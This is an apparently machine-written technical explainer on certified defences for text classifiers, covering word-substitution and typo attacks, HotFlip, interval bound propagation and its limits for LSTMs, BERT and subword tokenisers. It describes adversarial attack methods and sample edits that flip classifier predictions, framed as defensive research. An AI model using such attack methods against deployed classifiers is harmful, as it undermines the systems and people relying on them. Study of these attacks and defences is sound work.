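# Black-box and structure-dependent certified defences for text classifiers: which models each can cover

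## What does it mean to certify a text classifier, with or without seeing inside it?

A text classifier assigns a document to one of a fixed list of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and small edits that hardly matter to a human reader can change their answers. Researchers call the edited texts adversarial examples. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts the defences used in natural language processing (NLP) into three families: training on attacked texts, detecting or limiting suspicious changes to the input, and certification. A certified defence proves that no edit of a stated kind can alter the classifier's answer on a given text. A structure-dependent certificate is a proof computed from the network's layers and weights, while a black-box certificate needs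 only the network's outputs on chosen inputs.

### The word-substitution attack

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that correctly classified a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative. When "found" was changed to "discovered", the network classified the review as positive.

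Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, describe the attack as follows. A text X is a sequence of L words, x₁ to x_L. Every word x has a synonym set S(x), which holds the word itself and the words that the attacker may put in its place. The attacker chooses at most R of the L positions and replaces the word at each with a member of its synonym set. The permitted texts are then

B(X) = { X′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(xᵢ) for every i, and X′ differs from X in at most R positions }.

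Ye and colleagues mostly set R = L, the hardest case, in which the attacker may change every word at once but may not insert, delete or reorder words. The setup also assumes that the defender has the attacker's synonym table in advance. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) say in *S-GBT* that this assumption is often unrealistic.

The table usually comes from embeddings, the vectors of numbers by which a network represents words. Words with similar uses get nearby vectors, so a word's nearest neighbours are candidate synonyms, but they can also be opposites. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, found that the closest neighbour of "bad" in a widely used set of vectors was "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. Jia and colleagues therefore took neighbours from "counter-fitted" vectors, which keep opposites apart. They allowed at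 most eight neighbours per word and used a language model to remove substitutions that made the sentence much less probable. Ye and colleagues also started from counter-fitted vectors but kept every word above a similarity threshold. A certificate covers only the substitutions in its table, so if the table pairs "good" with "bad", the certificate proves that swapping them doesn't change the classifier's prediction, even where it should.

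Giving all synonyms the same vector would ensure, without a separate proof, that substituting them never changes the classifier's answer. But this can also merge words with opposite meanings, because a synonym of a word's synonym may not be a synonym of the word itself. When Jia and colleagues merged each word with its neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary fell into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

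### What a certificate asserts

Write f for the classifier and y for the correct label of the text X. Ye and colleagues call f certified robust at X if

f(X′) = f(X) = y for every X′ in B(X),

and Bouri and colleagues use the same condition six years later. It has two parts. That the answer stays the same across B(X) is the certificate proper, and proving it takes no knowledge of the right label. That the answer is also correct is a separate matter. A useless classifier that calls every review positive would earn a certificate on every text, including all the negative reviews it gets wrong, which is why results in this field count only texts where both parts hold.

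Running the classifier on every permitted text would establish the condition, but there can be far too many texts to check. When the attacker may change all the words, the number of permitted texts is the product of the sizes of the synonym sets. A review with a hundred replaceable words and one alternative for each has 2¹⁰⁰ variants, about 10³⁰. For IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. At a billion texts per second, checking every variant of the median review would take about 300 trillion years.

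### Why surviving an attack proves little

Nobody can check every permitted text, so researchers usually run attacks on the classifier and count how often it withstands them. But an attack covers only a small fraction of the permitted texts.

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *HotFlip: White-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, is a good case because its shortcuts are easy to see. It mainly changes single characters. The classifier receives each character as a vector with a 1 in the place of that character and 0 everywhere else, so swapping *a* for *b* subtracts 1 in one place and adds 1 in another. If J is the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse, then the estimated effect of the swap is

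∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾.

A single backward pass through the network yields this estimate for every possible swap. To combine several swaps, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps only a handful of the most promising partial edits at each step. The method is fast, and it made a news classifier misclassify more than 90% of the texts, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors that the network made with high confidence. But the estimate treats the loss as linear, and the beam search discards combinations that might have worked.

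In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) measured how much such an attack can miss, using a setting small enough to search completely. Their texts were single sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and their classifier took characters as input. The attacker could make up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. The largest permitted set in the test data held 1,436,026 texts, which is a lot to search but feasible. They trained the same kind of network in four ways and measured accuracy on the original sentences, under HotFlip, and under exhaustive search, where one wrong answer anywhere in the permitted set counts as a failure.

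| Training | Original sentences | Under HotFlip | Under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| With interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The adversarially trained network looks almost immune to HotFlip, scoring 74.9%, but exhaustive search lowers its score to 25.8%. The gap arises partly because Huang and colleagues also used HotFlip to generate the network's training examples. Testing with HotFlip also places this network slightly above the one trained with interval bounds (limits on how far each activation in the network can move), although exhaustive search puts the second network 47 percentage points ahead.

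One sentence on which HotFlip failed to change the classifier's answer was "you've seen them a million times", which has 2,951 variants under these rules. Changing "seen" to "sern", just one of the three typos allowed, flipped the answer from negative to positive.

The gap is sometimes narrower. For a word-level network on the same sentences, tested with synonyms instead of typos, adversarial training gave 76.8% accuracy under HotFlip and 74.6% under exhaustive search. The permitted sets were far smaller, with at most 5,136 texts each. Full IMDB reviews are at the other extreme, where no exhaustive search exists to show what an attack has missed.

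### Three measures of accuracy

Ideally, we would measure robust accuracy, the share of test texts for which the classifier answers correctly on every permitted variant. The last column of the table above gives its exact value. When exhaustive search is infeasible, three measurable numbers bound robust accuracy.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered test texts. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy against one particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right and for which a method also finds a certificate. If the attack stays within B(X), and a text that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure, then

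certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The first inequality holds because every certified text is robust, but the proof method may be too crude to certify every robust text. The second holds because the attack may miss a successful substitution. A stronger attack can only lower the adversarial figure and a sharper proof can only raise the certified one, so improving either can narrow the range in which the true figure lies.

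Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which are lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy, are sometimes close. Jia and colleagues used interval bounds to train a convolutional neural network (CNN, described below) on IMDB. Its accuracy was 75.0% against a genetic algorithm, an attack that repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate texts, and its certified accuracy was 74.2%. Its robust accuracy on those test reviews therefore lies between these two figures. Training this way lowered clean accuracy to 81%, from 89% for a normally trained CNN.

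They also trained a CNN on reviews with random synonym substitutions added, and the two numbers were 35.2% and 0.3%. Its robust accuracy could be almost anything in between. The 0.3% may only mean that the bounds are loose for a network trained without regard to them, so it isn't evidence that attackers can change the model's prediction on nearly every review. A low certified accuracy depends on the proof method as well as the model, though people often read it as a verdict on the model alone.

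### The models

Four kinds of classifier recur in this literature. They differ in the units of text they take as input and in how they combine them, and both differences affect which proofs are possible.

The word-level convolutional neural network, or CNN, is the simplest. In Kim's version each word becomes a vector of 300 numbers. A filter, which is a set of learned weights w, slides along the text and computes one number for each window of h words:

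cᵢ = g(w · xᵢ:ᵢ₊ₕ₋₁ + b),

where xᵢ:ᵢ₊ₕ₋₁ stands for the vectors in the window joined end to end, b is a constant and g is a simple non-linear function. Kim used windows of three, four and five words, with 100 filters for each length. The network keeps only the largest value that each filter produces anywhere in the text, and a final layer turns these 300 maxima into a probability for each category. Replacing one word changes one input vector and the few windows that contain it.

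A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, works through the text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. In the notation of Bouri and colleagues, the memory cₜ and the output hₜ after word t are

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + Iₜ ⊙ gₜ and hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate fₜ sets how much old memory survives, the input gate Iₜ sets how much of the new content gₜ enters, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the memory shows. All of them depend on the current word and the previous output. A substitution early in a review can thus affect every later step, and so can any imprecision in a bound on its effect.

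Character-level CNNs process text as characters rather than words. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) describes one that takes the first 1,014 characters of a text, drawn from an alphabet of 70, and passes them through six convolutional and three fully connected layers. Such a network can learn from misspellings and emoticons, which a word-level model typically lumps together as "unknown word". This sensitivity to spelling also makes it brittle. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that when one typo changed "local" to "loral", the nearest neighbours of the word's internal representation in a character-based network became words like "moral" and "coral".

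BERT is much larger, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters in its smaller version and 24 layers and 340 million parameters in its bigger one. It is a transformer, a type of model whose central operation, self-attention, lets the representation of each unit depend on all the others in the text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), who introduced it in *BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding*, first trained it to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. To turn it into a classifier, developers add a small output layer and train it further on labelled examples. The resulting classifier is accurate on clean text but can still be vulnerable to attack. Ye and colleagues measured 91% clean accuracy for an ordinary BERT on IMDB and 20.1% under one substitution attack.

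BERT takes subword tokens as input, each a word or a piece of a word from a vocabulary of 30,000. The splitting procedure, WordPiece, first cuts the text at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the start, then repeats this on what remains. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "johanson", which may become "johan" followed by "son", with a mark on the second piece to show that it continues a word. Each token's input vector is the sum of an embedding for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. A common word may be one token while a rarer synonym is three, so an attacker who substitutes a single word can change the number of input vectors as well as their values.

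### What "black-box" can describe

The term turns up in three different roles here, and papers rarely say which one they mean.

"Black-box" most often describes the attacker. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, as HotFlip does, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the model's answers. This difference in access matters a lot for defences without a proof. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that HotFlip succeeded 98.2% of the time against a classifier with no adversarial training, 95.6% against one trained on adversarial examples from a black-box attack, and 69.3% against one trained on examples from HotFlip itself. A certificate holds whatever access the attacker has. It covers every text in B(X), so even an attacker who knows all the weights cannot find a text there that changes the prediction.

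"Black-box" can also describe the certifier, meaning whoever produces the proof, as it does in "black-box certificate". Ye and colleagues likewise call their method "structure-free" because it uses only the model's responses to queries.

Certification also involves a trainer, the person who prepares the model. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a paper on images, contrasts a company that runs a classification service with a customer who pays to use it. Only the company can send gradients through the model while building a defence, but both might want a certificate.

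SAFER requires less access to certify a classifier than to train it. Its proof needs only outputs, but Ye and colleagues first train the classifier on randomly altered texts, and for BERT they adjust the weights of the top layer. Somebody who can only query a finished model could run the same proof, but it might certify very little. Salman and colleagues note that, for images, the guarantee applies to any classifier but the bounds are very loose after ordinary training.

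Certifying a text classifier means proving that no permitted change to a text will change its answer. A black-box certificate must hold even if the classifier could be any function, in which case its answer on one text implies nothing about its answer on another. Ye and colleagues accept that without structural information one would have to check every candidate text. They instead certify a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over the original's answers on randomly altered copies of the text. The behaviour of this vote is constrained whatever the original classifier is. The alternative is to derive bounds for the operations inside the network, but this work depends on the architecture. Bouri and colleagues still derive their 2026 bounds separately for the LSTM and the CNN, although they note that large language models used as classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial changes.

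## How does interval bound propagation prove robustness, and what must it know about the model?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a lower and an upper limit for every value inside a network, and these limits hold for any permitted text the attacker chooses. It starts with limits on the word embeddings, uses them to derive limits on the first layer's outputs, and continues layer by layer to the category scores. If the lower limit on one category's score is above the upper limits on all the others, the classifier gives the same answer on every permitted text.

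Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used the method to train large image classifiers with proofs of robustness. An image attacker changes each pixel value by a small amount, so the possible values form an interval. Jia et al. (2019) and Huang et al. (2019) worked out how to apply the method to text by turning the list of words an attacker can choose from into intervals.

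### From a synonym set to a box

Let φ(w) be the embedding of the word w, and φ(w)ⱼ its j-th coordinate. For each position i in the text, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest value of every coordinate over the word's synonym set:

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(xᵢ).

These limits define the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the embeddings of all the words in the set. A word without synonyms gets a box of zero size. Since every position has its own box, the boxes together cover every combination of substitutions. A review with 100 replaceable words and eight alternatives for each has 9¹⁰⁰ variants, but computing its boxes requires only 900 embeddings.

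A box also contains points that match no word, so IBP can fail to certify a classifier that is robust. Suppose embeddings have just two coordinates, and a word and its only synonym lie at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.3). The box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the second, so it includes (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5), which match neither word. Now let the first layer add the two coordinates. Both words give 0.7, so swapping them has no effect, but over the whole box the sum ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. If the classifier answers "positive" whenever the sum exceeds 0.6, it is robust to this swap, but IBP cannot prove it because the lower bound of 0.5 is below the threshold.

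IBP thus has to show that the answer stays the same over the entire box, which is more than robustness to synonyms requires. A successful proof therefore covers the real synonyms, but the proof can fail even if the only points that change the answer are ones no attacker can reach.

### A rule for each operation

After the input layer, IBP needs one rule for each kind of operation in the network. A rule takes intervals for the operation's inputs and returns an interval containing every output that inputs in those intervals could produce. If the input intervals are valid for all permitted texts, so is the output interval, and applying the rules in order gives valid limits for the whole network.

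Affine layers multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add up the results and add a constant. Fully connected layers, convolutions and averages all have this form. The output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Gowal and colleagues express this through the centre μ and the radius r of each interval, where the radius is half the width:

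μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r.

Here W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. In the example above, the centre is (0.3, 0.4), the radius is (0.1, 0.1) and both weights are 1. The sum therefore has centre 0.7 and radius 0.2, which again gives limits of 0.5 and 0.9.

Activation functions such as the sigmoid, tanh and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) never decrease as their input rises, so IBP applies the function to both limits. ReLU, for example, turns the interval from −0.3 to 0.1 into one from 0 to 0.1. When a model takes a maximum over all the windows of a text, as Kim's CNN does, the new lower limit is the largest of the lower limits, and the new upper limit is the largest of the upper ones.

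These rules are enough for a CNN. LSTMs and attention also multiply activations by each other, and Jia and colleagues derived the rules for bounding those products. If two numbers each lie in an interval, the smallest and largest possible values of their product are among the four products of their limits. For example, if a forget gate lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and a memory entry between −1 and 2, the four products are −0.5, 1.0, −0.9 and 1.8, so the result lies between −0.9 and 1.8. A dot product of two vectors is a sum of such products, so IBP adds up their lower limits and their upper limits separately.

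Attention also uses the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight at position c is exp(s_c) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all positions j. It is largest when s_c is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible, so its upper limit is

exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), with the sum over all j other than c.

Swapping u and ℓ gives the lower limit. For two positions with scores between 0 and 1, each weight has limits of 0.27 and 0.73. But if the two scores are always equal, both weights are always 0.5. Separate intervals don't capture this relationship, or even that the weights add up to 1, so the two upper limits add up to 1.46.

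### The final test

The last layer produces a score for each category. IBP has proved that the answer is y on every permitted text if

ℓ_y > u_k for every other category k,

that is, if the lowest possible score for y is above the highest possible score of each rival. When y is the correct label, the text counts towards certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues' film-review classifiers produce only one score, whose sign decides between positive and negative, so for them the test is whether the interval lies entirely on one side of zero.

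When a model outputs several scores, comparing their separate limits can make the test fail at the last step even though the prediction is robust. Suppose the final hidden activation h lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the two scores are h + 0.1 and h. The first score is always 0.1 higher, but the intervals, 0.6 to 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.9, overlap, so the test fails. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last affine layer with the test, subtracting one score's formula from the other's before they apply any limits. In the example, h cancels and leaves 0.1, which is positive, so the test passes. On images, this gave a small but consistent improvement.

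### Why the intervals become too wide

The same loss occurs between any two layers, where no merging prevents it. Suppose two activations both equal x and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if x lies between −1 and 1, IBP gives both activations that interval and computes an interval from −2 to 2 for their difference.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out the size of this effect for networks made only of linear layers, with weight matrices W₁ to W_L. If the input box has radius r, the true radius of the output and the radius that IBP computes are

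|W_L ⋯ W₁| r and |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| r.

When the weight matrices are multiplied together to compute the true radius, positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes the absolute value of each layer's weights before multiplying, so nothing cancels. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius, with 1 meaning that IBP is exact. In randomly initialised networks, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

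They also give a ReLU example in which this prevents IBP from certifying a small network that is robust. The wrong category's score is always at least 0.3 below the right one's, but IBP can only show that it is at most 0.6 above. Huang and colleagues used a single convolutional layer in each of their text classifiers and warned that the bounds would probably be looser in deeper networks.

### When the attacker may change only a few words

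Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word at once, so a separate box for each word position works well. Huang and colleagues limit the attacker to at most δ substitutions. A box around all the texts this permits is much too large, because it also contains the texts in which every word has changed. For example, if each substitution in a 50-word sentence can raise some first-layer activation by up to 0.1, three substitutions can raise it by at most 0.3, but the box allows an increase of 5.0.

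They use a different shape, a simplex, which here means the set of all weighted averages of a list of corner points. Join the embeddings of the original text end to end into one long vector x₀. Let p₁ to p_M be the vectors of all M texts that differ from the original by exactly one substitution. The corners are x₀ itself and the M points

vₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀),

each of which pushes one substitution δ times as far as it really goes.

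The simplex contains every permitted text. If the attacker makes δ substitutions at different positions, each one changes a separate part of the long vector, so the new text is x₀ plus the δ individual changes. This equals the average of the δ matching corners, because each of these corners is x₀ plus one change multiplied by δ, and averaging divides that change by δ. If the attacker makes fewer substitutions, x₀ fills the unused places in the average. The simplex has only M + 1 corners, while the number of permitted texts grows exponentially with δ.

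An affine function on a simplex takes its smallest and largest values at corners, and a non-decreasing activation function preserves their order. Huang and colleagues can therefore run each corner through the first layer and record the smallest and largest value of every activation. In the 50-word example, this gives a rise of at most 0.3, the correct answer. From the second layer on, they use ordinary interval bounds.

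That return to boxes limits the simplex's benefit. In their word-level classifier, each first-layer filter reads a window of five words. The later layers treat the windows as independent, so the bounds allow for the worst change in every window at once, even though that could take far more than δ substitutions. The simplex can therefore tighten the bounds only within each window. If all five words are replaceable and each can raise the filter's output by 0.1, the box allows an increase of 0.5 and the simplex for δ = 3 allows 0.3. If only one of the five is replaceable, the box allows 0.1 but the simplex still allows 0.3, because its corner moves that word three times as far as a substitution can. Both limits are valid, so a certifier could compute both and keep the narrower one.

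The size of the simplex also depends on how far apart the synonyms' embeddings are. When Huang and colleagues replaced ordinary embeddings with counter-fitted ones, which place synonyms closer together, IBP could certify up to 33.2% more sentences. The largest gain was for a normally trained network with one permitted substitution, and clean accuracy fell slightly.

### Training on the worst case

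IBP can be applied to any network whose operations all have rules for propagating bounds, but it proves almost nothing about a normally trained one. It certified Jia and colleagues' normally trained CNN on only one of 1,000 IMDB reviews (0.1%). Loose bounds are only part of the reason. The same network withstood the genetic attack on only 7.9% of the reviews, so even a perfect proof method could not have certified more than that without a different network.

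IBP training produces one by including the limits in the quantity that training minimises. For each training text, Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) × (loss on the original text) + κ × (upper limit on the loss over all permitted texts),

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst case counts. With several categories, one gets the upper limit by setting the correct category's score to its lower limit and all the other scores to their upper limits, then computing the loss as usual. Gradient descent works on this upper limit just as it does on an ordinary loss. It can lower the limit by making the network less sensitive to synonyms, and also by choosing weights for which the intervals are less wasteful.

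Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with a much slower, nearly exact solver on image classifiers. For a network trained with IBP on handwritten digits, IBP guaranteed an error rate of at most 8.21% under attack, and the solver guaranteed at most 8.05%. The two guarantees were close because training had adapted the network to IBP. Mao and colleagues note that networks trained with IBP regularly beat networks trained with tighter bounds, which earlier work attributed to tighter bounds being harder to optimise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

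Two details of the training matter a lot for text. One is a trainable layer that Jia and colleagues place between the stored embeddings and the box. They compute

φ(w) = ReLU(g(φ_pre(w))),

where φ_pre(w) is the stored embedding and g is an affine function that the network learns. This layer processes each word on its own, so they can pass every synonym through it separately and draw the box around the results. In the earlier example, let g return the sum of the two coordinates and the first minus the second. The synonyms move to (0.7, −0.3) and (0.7, 0.1), and ReLU changes these to (0.7, 0) and (0.7, 0.1). The new box has no width in its first coordinate, and IBP can now prove that the sum exceeds 0.6.

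When Jia and colleagues left out the learned layer or drew the box before it, their CNN reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews, compared with 72.5% for the full method. They also compared the sizes of the boxes before and after the layer, relative to how widely each coordinate varies across the vocabulary. By this measure, the layer shrank the boxes of 78.2% of the words that have synonyms after IBP training, compared with 54.5% after normal training.

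Training on full-sized boxes from the start is difficult, so both Gowal and colleagues and Jia and colleagues begin with boxes of zero size and enlarge them gradually. With full-sized boxes throughout, certified accuracy on the development reviews fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for the CNN, and from 62.5% to 43.7% for an LSTM. The size of the drop also depends on the schedule for κ. When Jia and colleagues kept both κ and the box size fixed, the LSTM recovered to 62.0%, while the CNN fell a little further, to 65.3%.

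### What the trained networks achieve

Jia and colleagues tested three kinds of network on IMDB. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, averages the word embeddings and passes the average through a small network, so it ignores word order. The other two, a CNN and an LSTM, process the embeddings in context before averaging the results.

They also used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker may change only the second. On this task they tested a bag-of-words model and a decomposable attention model, which compares each word of one sentence with each word of the other. The table gives accuracy under the genetic attack, followed by certified accuracy, both in percent. "Random synonyms" means ordinary training on texts with random substitutions added.

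| Task and model | Normal training | Random synonyms | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, decomposable attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

On the long IMDB reviews, IBP training roughly doubles accuracy under attack compared with training on random synonyms. On SNLI, where the attacker can change only one sentence, the attention model gains just 2.9 points. IBP's main benefit there is that 72.4% of the test pairs can be certified, instead of 1.4%.

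The attention result comes from a fairly easy case. Each attention score is a dot product between a vector from the premise and a vector from the second sentence. The premise cannot change, so one of the two vectors is fixed and the dot product is no harder to bound than an affine layer. In a transformer's self-attention, both vectors can change, which makes the dot product harder to bound.

After IBP training, the attack also succeeded mostly on reviews that the CNN had already classified with low confidence. Jia and colleagues looked at development reviews that the CNN classified correctly until the genetic attack altered them. The normally trained CNN had been more than 70% confident in the correct answer on 92% of these reviews, compared with 14% for the IBP-trained one. Against the IBP-trained CNN, the attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed.

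The attacker cannot replace words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of Jia and colleagues' synonym table, so IBP training would strongly encourage a network to base its answers on them. Such a network could be certified without learning to treat synonyms alike. Jia and colleagues deleted these words before classifying a review, but this only partly removes the shortcut, because 24,389 words in the vocabulary have no synonyms in the table either.

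### The cost in clean accuracy

IBP training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB by eight points and the bag-of-words model's on SNLI from 83% to 79%. In a more recent comparison, Bouri and colleagues found a similar drop for a CNN on IMDB, from 89.7% to 81.7%. The accuracy of their bidirectional LSTM fell further, from 89.1% to 77.6% on IMDB and from 74.7% to 54.3% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted into ten topics.

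Jia and colleagues' CNN reached only 86% clean accuracy on its own training reviews, lower than the normally trained CNN's accuracy on reviews it had never seen, so overfitting does not explain its lower accuracy. Making the network deeper or wider did not fix this. Jia and colleagues suggested that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

According to Mao and colleagues' analysis, tight intervals constrain the weights. IBP is exact for two linear layers only if, for each input and output, all paths between them through the hidden layer contribute with the same sign. If the layers have d inputs and d outputs and no weight is zero, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely. For d = 100, that is 199 signs out of 10,000. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training pushes image classifiers close to this condition. A network constrained this way can represent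 far fewer functions, which would explain why it fits even its training data poorly. Their experiments did not include text, but the argument concerns the layers, not the kind of input.

### Why recurrent networks are harder

The LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy of the three IMDB models. Every word adds a step to its calculation, and each step can widen the intervals. Jia and colleagues checked whether this rules out long-term memory. They trained an LSTM to report whether the first and last words of a short sequence were the same, while the attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, though the training sequences were only three to ten words long.

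Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, explain how intervals can grow even when the network itself is forgetting. One of their examples has a memory of two numbers, a and b, and each step replaces them with

0.6a + 0.6b and −0.6a + 0.6b.

This rotates the memory and shortens it by about 15%, so after 20 steps less than 4% of the original length remains. IBP drops the minus sign, so both radii grow by 20% at every step and are 38 times as large after 20 steps.

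Trained LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) behaved the same way. Xie and Alanwar altered one word's embedding and measured the largest change for which IBP could still certify the answer. When the word was 16 steps from the end of the text, that change was at most about one eight-thousandth of what it was for the last word. At 128 steps or more, IBP certified nothing. These networks were trained normally, and Jia and colleagues' 63.0% shows how much IBP training can improve on this.

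Some newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba and minGRU, avoid this problem by multiplying each memory entry by its own forgetting factor, which is never negative and depends on the input but not on the previous memory. This involves no rotation, so carrying the intervals from step to step adds no further looseness. Any remaining looseness comes from computing the factors and the new content. Xie and Alanwar trained small minGRU-type networks on IMDB with synonym boxes like those of Jia and colleagues. Their best training method reached 83.7% clean accuracy and certified 72.2% of the reviews. Each certificate holds even if any number of copies of a particular neutral passage come before the review, with synonyms substituted in every copy.

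### What IBP needs from the model

The certifier must have the weights, because the rule r′ = |W| r uses all of them. Someone who can only send texts to the classifier and read its outputs therefore cannot compute the intervals.

The certifier also needs a bounding rule for every operation between the embeddings and the scores, and it cannot complete the calculation if one is missing. IBP is modular, which makes this requirement easier to meet. Jia and colleagues wrote rules for products and softmax rather than for whole LSTM or attention models, so the same rules work in any other network that contains those operations. A new architecture may need new rules, but the argument that valid input intervals produce valid output intervals stays the same.

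In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) present a library that assembles the bounds automatically. It follows a network's graph of operations and applies the rule for each one, much as deep-learning software does for gradients. The library specialises in tighter bounds than IBP's, but they note that IBP also extends easily to general networks.

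Other structure-dependent methods depend more closely on the particular model. Bouri and colleagues derive separate bounds for the LSTM and the CNN, each on the second derivatives of a whole cell or layer at once. Their method also loses most of its benefit on a CNN with ReLU and max-pooling, because the second derivatives of such a network are zero almost everywhere. IBP handles both operations with one-line rules.

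IBP needs an input with a fixed number of positions, each with a known list of possible embeddings. Huang and colleagues exclude contextual embeddings, where a word's vector depends on the words around it, because the first box or simplex must exist before the network mixes information between positions. Substitutions must also keep the positions aligned. If one lengthened the text by one unit, every later unit would shift and no longer match its box. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions for future work, and thought that IBP could in principle handle typos, although these allow more variants per word.

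Finally, IBP usually needs a network trained for the purpose. The proof is valid for any weights, but in 2026 Xie and Alanwar could certify none of their normally trained models against synonyms, and Jia and colleagues had found much the same in 2019. Because IBP is modular, its bounds will be correct for a new architecture, but they may be too wide to use. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) lists no IBP result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose.

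## Why do character and subword models cause trouble for interval bounds?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses one box for each input position. This suits a word-level model, because replacing a word with a synonym leaves the other words in place. In a character-level or subword model, the same replacement can shift everything after it, so each later box must contain every token that could end up there. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) identifies two main limitations of IBP. Inputs must have a fixed length, and they must lie in boxes.

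### How one substitution moves the rest of the text

Replacing "good" with "decent" in the phrase "a good film" lengthens it from 11 characters to 13. Position 8 changes from the *f* of "film" to the *t* of "decent", and the *f* moves to position 10. If the network accepts only a fixed number of characters, the replacement also pushes the last two characters of a long text out of the input.

Subword models have the same problem whenever a word and its replacement split into different numbers of tokens. BERT's tokeniser splits the surname "Johanson" into two pieces but keeps the commoner "Johnson" whole. Suppose an attacker may swap these two spellings in "John Johanson's film is not good." The lower-case version of BERT then receives one of these two sequences, where a hyphen marks a piece that continues a word:

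| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johanson | john | johan | -son | ' | s | film | is | not | good | . |
| Johnson | john | johnson | ' | s | film | is | not | good | . | (end) |

In a word-level model, only one vector would change. Here nine of the ten positions differ, so nine boxes must each contain two unrelated tokens. The box at position 8, for example, must contain both "not" and "good".

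IBP treats the positions as independent, so the boxes also contain every mixture of the two rows. One mixture follows the upper row up to position 7 and the lower row from position 8 onwards, which gives "john johanson's film is good." The attacker cannot produce this text, but IBP would have to prove that the classifier gives it the same answer as "john johanson's film is not good." The proof must fail if the classifier handles "not" correctly.

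More substitutions make this worse. If 50 earlier words each have a synonym that is one token longer, a position late in the review could hold any of 51 consecutive tokens of the original, so its box has to cover a couple of sentences' worth of tokens.

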